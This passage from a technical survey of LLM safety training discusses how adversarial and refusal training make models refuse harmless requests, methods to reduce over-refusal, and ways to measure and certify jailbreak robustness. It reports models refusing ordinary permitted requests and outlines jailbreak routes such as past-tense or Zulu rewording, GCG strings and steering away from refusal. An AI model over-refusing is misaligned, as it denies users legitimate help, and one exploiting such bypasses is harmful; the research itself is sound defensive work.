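Suppose a question about killing a person and one about killing a frozen computer program produce hidden states 1.5 apart. With a perturbation budget of $\epsilon = 1$, the model has to refuse everywhere within distance 1 of the harmful question's state, which leaves room for it to answer the harmless one. With $\epsilon = 2$, the refusal region includes the harmless question's state, so the model has to refuse that question too unless training moves the two states further apart.

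Adversarial training disturbs the internal states of harmful requests but not those of harmless ones, so it rewards a wide margin only on the harmful side. If the retain set contains few harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, little stops the refusal boundary from shifting to include such harmless requests.

Yi and colleagues looked for this effect by projecting Llama-3's hidden states onto two dimensions. Before adversarial training, harmless requests that looked harmful lay near ordinary harmless ones. Afterwards, they lay between the harmless and harmful groups. This shift is consistent with the rise in refusals, although a two-dimensional projection leaves out most of the hidden-state space.

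In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) explain how ordinary refusal training can make a model refuse harmless requests, even without disturbances. They found that harmful requests produce very similar gradients (vectors that give the change in loss for a small change in each weight), so their effects add up instead of cancelling out.

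For a harmless request that looks harmful, let $g_{ref}$ be the gradient for a refusal and $g_{help}$ the gradient for a helpful answer. Let $m$ be the log-probability of the refusal minus that of the helpful answer. One training step on harmful requests, with average gradient $\bar{g}$ and step size $\eta$, changes $m$ by approximately

$$\Delta m \approx \eta\, \bar{g} \cdot (g_{ref} - g_{help})$$

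Suppose a model has two weights, with $\bar{g} = (3, 0)$, $g_{ref} = (2, 1)$, $g_{help} = (0.5, 1)$ and $\eta = 0.1$. The log-odds of refusing the harmless request rather than answering it change by $0.1 \times 3 \times 1.5 = 0.45$. This makes refusal about 1.6 times as likely relative to answering, even though the training step didn't include that request.

Training on the helpful answer can also favour refusal. A step along $g_{help}$ raises the log-probability of the helpful answer by 0.125 and that of the refusal by 0.2. Chen and colleagues therefore remove the part of $g_{help}$ that lies along the main directions of the harmful gradients. Here that leaves $(0, 1)$, which raises both log-probabilities by 0.1 and so no longer favours refusal. However, training on the harmful requests still raises $m$ by 0.45. The full method, GOAL, also trains the model to keep the hidden states of harmful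 requests apart from those of their harmless neighbours.

### Ways to limit over-refusal

The most common remedy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty on harmless text:

$$D_{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p) = \sum_t p_0(t) \ln \frac{p_0(t)}{p(t)}$$

Here $p_0(t)$ and $p(t)$ are the probabilities that the original and the new model give to token $t$. Suppose the original begins a helpful answer with probability 0.9 and a refusal with probability 0.1. The penalty is 0.01 if these change to 0.85 and 0.15, and 0.37 if they change to 0.5 and 0.5. It therefore permits small changes but discourages large ones. It also preserves any over-refusal the original model already had.

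Sheshadri's Llama-3 model was trained with a KL penalty on ordinary conversations, and its MT-Bench score stayed within 0.1 of the original. Hu's CAT and DAT models also used this penalty and kept their MMLU scores on Llama, but both refused over half of XSTest's harmless requests. The penalty evidently doesn't prevent refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Adding harmless requests that look harmful to the training data helps more. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B Chat on 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless ones that looked harmful, each paired with an appropriate answer. Refusals on OR-Bench's hard set fell from 73.5% to 34.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 23.0% with GOAL. On OKTest, which was not in the training data, they fell from 24.0% to 7.7% and 3.0%, respectively. The share of harmful JailbreakBench requests handled safely stayed at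 96%, and MMLU scores hardly changed.

Most of the improvement therefore came from better examples, and GOAL added a further gain. The main safety tests used collections of harmful requests instead of adaptive attacks, so they don't show whether a model with heavy adversarial training could recover as much helpfulness without losing robustness.

A developer can also correct the model while it runs, as Yi's LATPC does in its calibration step. If its classifier for harmless requests that look harmful gives state $h$ a score of $w \cdot h + b$, LATPC shifts the state along $w$ by

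$$\delta = \frac{\ln\frac{P_0}{1-P_0} - w \cdot h - b}{\|w\|}$$

where $P_0$ is a small target probability of looking harmful. With $w = (3, 4)$, $b = 0$, $h = (1, 1)$ and $P_0 = 0.01$, the score is 7 and the shift is $(-4.6 - 7)/5 = -2.3$. The negative sign means that the state moves towards ordinary harmless requests.

This calibration lowered over-refusal from 52.3% to 36.2% on Llama-3, from 83.1% to 45.0% on Mistral and from 48.5% to 33.1% on Gemma. The 36.2% figure for Llama-3 is uncertain because Yi's main results give 26.2%. The classifier learns only from two kinds of harmless request, so it could mistake a harmful request for a harmless one that looks harmful, and shift it towards compliance. That might explain why calibration made one attack more successful on Mistral.

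*Please refuse to answer me!* reduces over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, with contrastive decoding, which chooses the model's next words by comparing two sets of predictions. Llama-3's average over-refusal rate on three tests fell from 32.6% to 16.6%, while its refusal rate for malicious requests stayed at about 99%. An earlier decoding method lowered over-refusal to 19.9%, but it also lowered the refusal rate for malicious requests to 91.5%.

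### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Hu and colleagues varied the weight of DAT's KL penalty and the number of steps its adversary could take, then plotted robustness to inpainting against compliance on XSTest. At the same level of compliance, DAT was more robust than CAT or MixAT. Even when DAT-trained models complied almost as often as the original model, they were about as robust as models trained with earlier methods. Better training can therefore improve the trade-off, but developers still have to give up some robustness to get more compliance.

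The curve covers only inpainting, the attack that DAT's training prompts resemble. Training on diffusion prompts alone did better than DAT on both axes, refusing 18 fewer of the 250 harmless requests, but it left the model vulnerable to Best-of-N. In this comparison, DAT's extra refusals seem to be a side effect of making the model resist a different kind of attack.

Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance across their 21 models ($r = -0.032$). On OR-Bench, Llama-3 8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of toxic ones. Both rates were lower for Qwen2.5 7B (0.8% and 0.2%) and much higher for Airavata 7B (40.7% and 11.7%).

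So refusing more doesn't by itself make a model safer. But comparing different models can't show what happens when a developer trains one model harder, because a better training process may improve both rates at once. A comparison of only 21 models could also miss a moderate correlation. And a low rate of harmful compliance on these prompts doesn't mean a model is robust. In Kapoor's tests, two other Qwen2.5 models looked safe on plain requests but complied when jailbreak templates were used.

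In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) argue that the trade-off depends on how well a model resolves ambiguity. They tested four open reasoning models on 1,000 harmful prompts. The models' reasoning seldom explored a harmful reading, and when it did, the final answer tended to become harmful too. Kim and Kumar think such reasoning often just confirms a decision the model has already made.

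Their method gives a model one reward for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning, up to a cap, and another for giving a safe answer. When they applied the combined reward to the whole output, harmful reasoning spread to ordinary tasks and made the answers less helpful. Applying each reward only to its own part, the reasoning or the answer, avoided this. They report that their model has the best balance between safety and over-refusal among open models of similar size, but it has only 1.5 billion parameters. A company that shows users the model's reasoning would also have to hide its harmful parts.

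OpenAI developed a training method in which refusal is no longer the goal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) compares two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks. o3, trained to refuse, fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. GPT-5, trained with the new method, withheld the details even when the request was worded neutrally, but offered safety standards and other help.

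The method, called safe completion, scores an answer's helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$ from 0 to 1 and multiplies them:

$$r = h \times s$$

Full instructions for something dangerous might score $1 \times 0 = 0$, a bare refusal $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$, and general guidance without the dangerous details $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$. This scoring rewards the model for helping as far as it safely can. A refusal with an explanation and suggested alternatives also scores higher than a bare one.

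Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with safe completion and one with refusal training, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model gave safer answers when a request could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Overall, the two models were similarly safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests, though the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. In a separate test, human reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answers more helpful than the other model's 53% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time.

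Some of safe completion's gain in helpfulness comes from how responses are scored. The automatic grader gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with safety advice a higher one, so the largest improvement was on malicious requests. The gain on harmless requests was small but statistically significant. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, some of them harmless, safe completion matched refusal training on safety and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

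These results suggest that developers can avoid part of the trade-off by giving a model more options than full compliance and refusal. They don't show that this also works under adversarial training, because Yuan and colleagues didn't disturb embeddings or hidden states. LAT needs a safe target answer, but that answer doesn't have to be a refusal, so a developer could combine the two approaches by training the model to give a safe partial answer despite the disturbance. Writing good targets would be harder than reusing "I can't help with that", though.

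## Whether the uncovered regions can be listed or measured

Wider refusal would have fewer side effects if developers knew where refusal fails, because they could train on those gaps and leave the rest of the model alone. A list of untested prompts would be far too long to write out. Llama-3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about $10^{102}$ strings of twenty tokens. A computer testing a trillion of them every second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than $10^{30}$. Most of the strings are gibberish, but even if only one in $10^{50}$ made sense, about $10^{52}$ would remain.

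Hidden states offer more hope, since one entry in a list could stand for every prompt that leads to a similar state.

### Counting directions

Suppose a developer lists directions in representation space and counts any direction within 60 degrees of a listed one as covered. This tolerance is generous, since two directions 60 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.5, about what Joad and colleagues found between the refusal directions for different kinds of request.

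If we draw all directions as points on a sphere of radius 1, each entry covers a round cap. Let $\theta$ be the angle from the middle of the cap to its edge. The lines from the centre of the sphere to the cap fill a cone, and for angles of 45 degrees or more this cone fits inside a ball of radius $\sin\theta$. In $d$ dimensions, that ball has $(\sin\theta)^d$ times the volume of the whole one, so the cap's share of all directions is at most

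$$(\sin\theta)^d = (1-\cos^2\theta)^{d/2} \le e^{-d\cos^2\theta/2}$$

At 60 degrees, $\cos^2\theta$ is 0.25, so each entry covers at most $e^{-d/8}$ of all directions, and a complete list needs at least $e^{d/8}$ entries.

| Dimensions | Minimum number of entries |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2 |
| 50 | about 500 |
| 64 | about 3,000 |
| 4,096 | about $10^{222}$ |

A list of all directions in Llama-3 8B's 4,096 dimensions would be even longer than the list of twenty-token prompts. In 50 dimensions, there may be many times the minimum of 500 directions, but a computer could still work through them. Whether anyone can list the gaps therefore depends on how many dimensions matter for refusal.

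### How many dimensions matter for refusal

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tried to count the dimensions that control refusal. They say a behaviour needs $t$ dimensions if adding $t$ directions reliably produces it, removing them reliably suppresses it, further directions help little, and the model's answers stay coherent.

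They used three methods to extract one, two, three or five directions from 200 pairs of examples, then steered Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B with them. One direction was enough for refusals of harmful requests. The three methods gave different directions that worked about equally well, which is consistent with the cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found.

Removing five directions wasn't enough to stop refusals unrelated to safety, such as a model declining to explain nuclear fusion because its instructions tell it to refuse everything. Removing three or more directions also began to make Qwen's answers incoherent, so part of this failure may come from damage to the model. Each condition had only 50 test requests.

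Refusal of harmful requests can have several gaps even though one direction controls it, because the model computes its position along that direction from the whole request. A past-tense question, a Zulu translation and a coding task could each keep the refusal signal low for a different reason. A list of gaps has to cover the kinds of variation in harmful requests that affect this signal, which Wang and colleagues didn't count.

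Two earlier findings suggest that the number of uncovered regions might be manageable. Three components explained most of the variation in attack success across the models Che and colleagues studied, although this result covers only the attacks they tried. If later layers draw disturbed states into a few basins, as Finlayson and colleagues propose, a developer might be able to list basins instead of directions.

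### Coverage scores from software testing

Programmers can't run a program on every possible input, so they measure what share of its lines of code their tests execute. A line that no test has executed may contain an undetected bug. This measure doesn't work for a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same code. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei and colleagues instead counted the neurons that their tests activated. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares this to counting executed statements.

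Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one test:

$$NC(T) = \frac{|\{n : f(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Here $T$ is the set of tests, $N$ is the set of neurons, and $f(n,x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$. On three small networks that classify handwritten digits, a standard set of 10,000 test images reached coverage of only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6%.

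A high coverage score can still leave most of a network's behaviour untested. In a network of 20 neurons, one input might activate the first ten and another the remaining ten. Coverage would be 100%, but the tests would have produced only two of the about one million ($2^{20}$) possible combinations of active and inactive neurons.

Later criteria are more detailed. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes one that divides each neuron's range on the training data into $k$ sections and counts how many the tests reach, and another that counts values outside that range. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes criteria for pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers, such as whether changing the sign of one independently changes the sign of the other. Criteria for pairs come closer to covering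 combinations of neurons, but pairs are only a tiny part of all the combinations.

Developers hoped that a network tested and retrained to a higher coverage score would also be more robust. Dong, Liu and colleagues checked this on image classifiers in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They trained 25 models and retrained each one separately on images from three kinds of attack, for 100 models in all. They compared eight coverage criteria with two measures of robustness and 15 measures of attack and defence.

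Dong and colleagues found that coverage and robustness were only weakly related, and concluded that improving coverage doesn't help to improve robustness. Their two robustness measures are approximations, and they tested image classifiers, which differ from chatbots. But the study removes the main reason to assume that a higher neuron coverage score means fewer failures.

### Neuron coverage and jailbreaks

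Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, examined which of these criteria could be computed for a language model. They found that criteria requiring each neuron's range over all the training data were impractical. Storing the hidden states for 8,000 queries, which they estimated to be 0.0002% of the training data, took 5.2 terabytes. At that rate, the full data would need about 2.6 million terabytes.

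The five remaining criteria mostly count active neurons, patterns among the most active ones, or clusters of activity. Zhou and colleagues found that ordinary queries and jailbreaks produced clearly different coverage. A detector built on these differences classified an average of 93.61% of queries correctly, and could do so as early as the first token of the answer.

This uses coverage to recognise attacks. It doesn't show that a model tested to a higher coverage score has fewer gaps. The detector would also be hard to use alone. If one query in a thousand were a jailbreak and the detector had the same error rate on jailbreaks and other queries, it would raise about 68 false alarms for every jailbreak it caught.

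### Coverage of known harms

A newer approach counts only directions related to harm. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, start with 100 known harmful prompts, record their hidden states in four middle layers, and find the 64 directions along which these states vary most. A new prompt $x$ with hidden state $h(x)$ then gets a score for each direction $v_j$:

$$f_j(x) = v_j \cdot (h(x) - \mu_0)$$

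where $\mu_0$ is the average state of the 100 prompts. The simplest of their six criteria is the share of directions on which at least one test prompt scores above 5. Others count ten levels of intensity along each direction, the 2,016 pairs of directions that can be active together, or 32 clusters of states. One looks for prompts that lie far from the middle of their cluster.

Ordinary neuron coverage was almost useless for these models because a plain set of harmful prompts already scored 0.99 or 1.00, leaving almost no room for better tests to score higher. Adding harmless prompts to the tests raised scores on the five neuron-level criteria by an average of 22% on one benchmark and 43% on another, but raised scores on the new criteria by only 0.8% and 2.7%. When Wei and colleagues added successful jailbreaks, scores on the new criteria rose by 7.7% and 17.9%, compared with 5.8% and 11.0%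 for the same number of ordinary harmful prompts.

These criteria can help testers choose prompts. In one experiment, where 70% of the candidate attacks had failed, selecting half the batches with the new criteria yielded 110 to 115 successful attacks, compared with 89 using neuron coverage. The prompts selected with the new criteria also covered more categories of harm.

The scores have a serious limitation, however, because the directions come from harms that the developer already knows. When Wei and colleagues took directions from two categories of harm and tested with prompts from two others, the score fell by 25%. If a type of harm is missing from the initial 100 prompts, it may have no direction of its own, and the developer can't tell from the score that the tests have missed it.

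Gaps within known harms can also remain when the score is full. On Qwen2.5 7B, a plain set of harmful prompts already activated 99 to 100% of the directions and about 100% of the pairs, so adding successful jailbreaks could barely raise either score. In a case study on another model, the prompt that raised the pair score most was a harmless question about protecting user data from hackers, which activated 24 directions at once.

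Wei and colleagues measured the quality of test sets, but they didn't train models on sets with different scores and compare how often those models failed. Such an experiment would need sets of equal size and attacks from outside the calibration data, since a larger or more familiar set could reduce failures for other reasons.

### Coverage of harmless states

In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) used a coverage score that they could connect to a model's behaviour. Their method adds a vector $\Delta h$ to each hidden state $h$ while the model runs. They fit the matrix $\Delta$ so that this vector is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction for harmful ones. A new harmless prompt stays unaffected if its state lies in the span of the harmless training states.

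Projection-energy coverage measures how far this is true:

$$\text{cov}_k(b) = \frac{\|P_k b\|^2}{\|b\|^2}$$

Here $b$ is the state of a harmless test prompt, and $P_k$ keeps only the part of $b$ along the $k$ main directions of the harmless training states. If $b = (6, 3, 2)$ and the training states span the first two axes, the projection is $(6, 3, 0)$ and coverage is $45/49$, or about 0.92.

For Llama-3.1 8B, Sheng and colleagues kept 1,638 of the 4,096 directions and found coverage between 0.959 and 0.993 across the layers, compared with about 0.4 for a state pointing in a random direction. Removing all mathematical prompts from the training data lowered coverage of mathematical test prompts from 0.97 to 0.92 but barely changed the model's mathematics scores. Cutting the harmless training set from 14,000 prompts to 3,000 lowered coverage further, and the average score on four usefulness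 tests fell from 67.3 to 52.9.

A higher score therefore went with a more useful model, but not a safer one. With only 1,000 harmless prompts, coverage was even lower, yet the model blocked 99.7% of attacks, up from about 92%. The method had started to treat harmless requests as harmful, so the model refused more requests of all kinds.

A developer could compute the same score for harmful states, to measure how much of a new jailbreak's state lies in the space spanned by the states from earlier harmful prompts. Sheng and colleagues didn't do this, and even a high score could mislead, because refusal may depend on the small part of the state that training missed. Suppose a jailbreak produces the state $(10, 1)$, the training states span only the first coordinate, and refusal depends only on the second. Coverage is then $100/101$, or 99%.

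### Feature dictionaries as lists

The sparse autoencoder that Korznikov and colleagues used to steer Llama offers another way to make a list. It approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

where $b$ is a fixed vector, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $a_i$ is its strength, which is zero for most features. A dictionary of 65,536 features is a list that a developer could work through. Steering with each feature on 100 harmful requests would take about 6.6 million answers, which is expensive but possible.

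The listed features are only candidates for gaps, and their labels are little help in narrowing them down. In Korznikov's experiments, the features that weakened refusal most represented harmless concepts. They had this effect through steering, so a listed feature may mark a weakness that no prompt reaches.

A dictionary is also incomplete. The sum of its features only approximates the state, and the remainder could contain information that affects refusal. An autoencoder learns its features from a sample of text, so it may have no entry for things that are rare in that text, such as an obscure dialect or an unusual disguise, even though a developer would most want to find the states they produce.

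Testing features one at a time could miss a jailbreak that needs several together. Korznikov's combinations of random vectors suggest that such combined effects occur, but there are too many combinations to test them all. A dictionary of 65,536 features has about 2.1 billion pairs, and if 50 features can be active at once, there are roughly $10^{176}$ possible sets.

### Estimating failures from samples

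Developers who can't list the failures can still estimate how common they are. Suppose a model answers 10,000 randomly chosen requests without a single harmful answer. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. Setting this chance to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{10{,}000} \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000} = 0.03\%$$

The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. A rate just below this limit would still produce about 300,000 harmful answers in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take about three billion samples without a failure.

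The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble those that users will send, so we can learn little from it, or from the bound for DAT, about an attacker who picks the requests that work. If the assumptions of Wolf's theorem hold, an attacker needs to write only a few more sentences to elicit a behaviour that has been made far rarer.

Random sampling also affects the answers, because chatbots usually don't pick the most probable token every time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models without any jailbreak. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer, first when each model always chose the most probable token and then across 10,000 random samples.

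| Model | One answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If the grader wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, those errors alone would produce at least one apparent failure on 63% of requests. Olmo's figure was much lower with the same grader, which suggests that such errors don't explain most of Llama's 74%, though the grader might misjudge one model's style of refusal more often than the other's. Testing one answer per request missed most of the failures. It also missed a difference between Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which looked equally safe on single answers.

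### Using an unsafe model to measure a safe one

Taking 10,000 samples for every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues sample from a less safe version of the model. They make this version by steering the original away from refusal, then correct for the change with a method called importance sampling. If the original model gives an answer $x_i$ the probability $p(x_i)$ and the steered model gives it $q(x_i)$, the estimated failure rate from $k$ samples is

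$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers from the steered model are harmful, and each is a thousand times less likely under the original. The estimate is $100 \times 0.001 / 1{,}000$, or 0.01%. Sampling from the original model would typically need 10,000 answers to find one such failure.

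The method works best if the steered model complies more often but otherwise stays close to the original. Angell and colleagues therefore either mix the two models' predictions or steer only the first part of an answer and let the original model write the rest. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Steering therefore helps measure how the unsteered model behaves, even though almost certainly no prompt produces the steered states.

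The estimate is correct on average if the steered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. With a limited number of samples, it could still be far too low. For example, a steered model that writes blunt instructions might hardly ever produce a harmful answer disguised as a story, and a reader couldn't tell from the sample that such answers were missing.

Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes to the wording of a request could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording can be badly wrong for another. They applied extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and other rare values, to estimates from a test set to predict average and worst-case rates of harmful answers on new requests. Those predictions should hold only for new requests that resemble those in the test set.

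### Rare inputs

Other researchers choose a bad output and estimate how often a random input produces it, a problem Wu and Hilton set out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). Wu and Hilton eventually want to train a model to lower the estimated probability, even when nobody has found an input that triggers the output. Evan Hubinger's proposal to weight dangerous situations by how likely they are in deployment would need similar probabilities.

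Current work uses a chosen token as a stand-in for the bad output and estimates the probability that it becomes the model's most probable next token, for inputs drawn at random from a precisely defined distribution. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies cases where this probability is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Searching through text often finds no input that makes the chosen token most probable, and the estimate is then zero.

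An earlier method, quadratic logit decomposition, uses hidden states to estimate the probability of rare outputs. It splits each state into a part that favours the chosen token and a remainder, then combines parts from different inputs, which turns 10,000 real states into 100 million artificial ones. But it treats the two parts as independent, and when they aren't, it tends to overestimate the probability.

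Parulekar and Liu instead divide one very rare event into a series of more common ones. If $s$ measures how close a state comes to producing the chosen token, and $L_1, L_2, \dots, L_K$ are rising thresholds that end where it does, the probability is

$$P(s \ge L_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1})$$

with $L_0$ set so low that every state passes it. Nine steps with a probability of 10% each give one in a billion. At each step, the method discards the states that fall short, copies the rest, and moves the copies slightly so that they differ. A formula fitted to ordinary hidden states keeps them from drifting into implausible regions.

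This method was less biased than the earlier one on models with one and four layers, and about as accurate on a model with two. The earlier method did better when underestimates were penalized much more than overestimates, because its estimates tended to be too high. A developer worried about rare disasters might reasonably prefer the earlier method.

All these models are tiny, and predicting a single token is much simpler than recognising a harmful answer. The method also depends on a formula fitted to ordinary states. If a backdoor produced a state unlike any in the sample, as Paul Christiano's RSA-2048 trigger might, the formula could give a confident estimate that is far too low.

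### Certified bounds

A certificate would prove that the model does not fail on any input in a stated set. Such a proof was easy in the earlier refusal-margin example because a high enough score at one state guaranteed refusal throughout the ball around it.

Real networks have many layers, and a simple way to get a guarantee is to multiply together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a disturbance. Dong and colleagues used such a product as one of their robustness measures. If each of 20 layers can at most double a disturbance, the product is about a million. A refusal score of 5 then guarantees refusal only within a distance of about 0.000005, even if no real disturbance grows that much. In 2019, Dong and colleagues wrote that methods for verifying robustness didn't scale to the best networks of the time, especially for guarantees covering all inputs.

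Even a good certificate of this kind would apply only near the states the developer had chosen, so it would not cover requests that produce states far from all of them.

Certificates are easier to get for a filter placed in front of the model. Zhou and colleagues mention a defence called erase-and-check, which removes tokens from a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. Suppose the filter recognises a plain harmful request, and an attacker adds up to 20 tokens at the end. The defence runs the filter 21 times, once on the full prompt and once after removing each number of tokens from 1 to 20 from the end. One of these runs is on the original request, so the attack fails whichever tokens the attacker picked, including the optimised strings that GCG produces.

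The guarantee takes a lot of computation if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere. For a 30-token prompt with up to five insertions, the filter has to check as many as 174,437 versions. Each extra check also adds a chance of a false alarm. For example, removing the last three words of "How do I kill a frozen program?" leaves "How do I kill", which a filter might well block.

The certificate also applies only if the original request is still in the prompt, word for word. If an attacker translates it into Zulu or puts it in the past tense, removing tokens won't recover the original.
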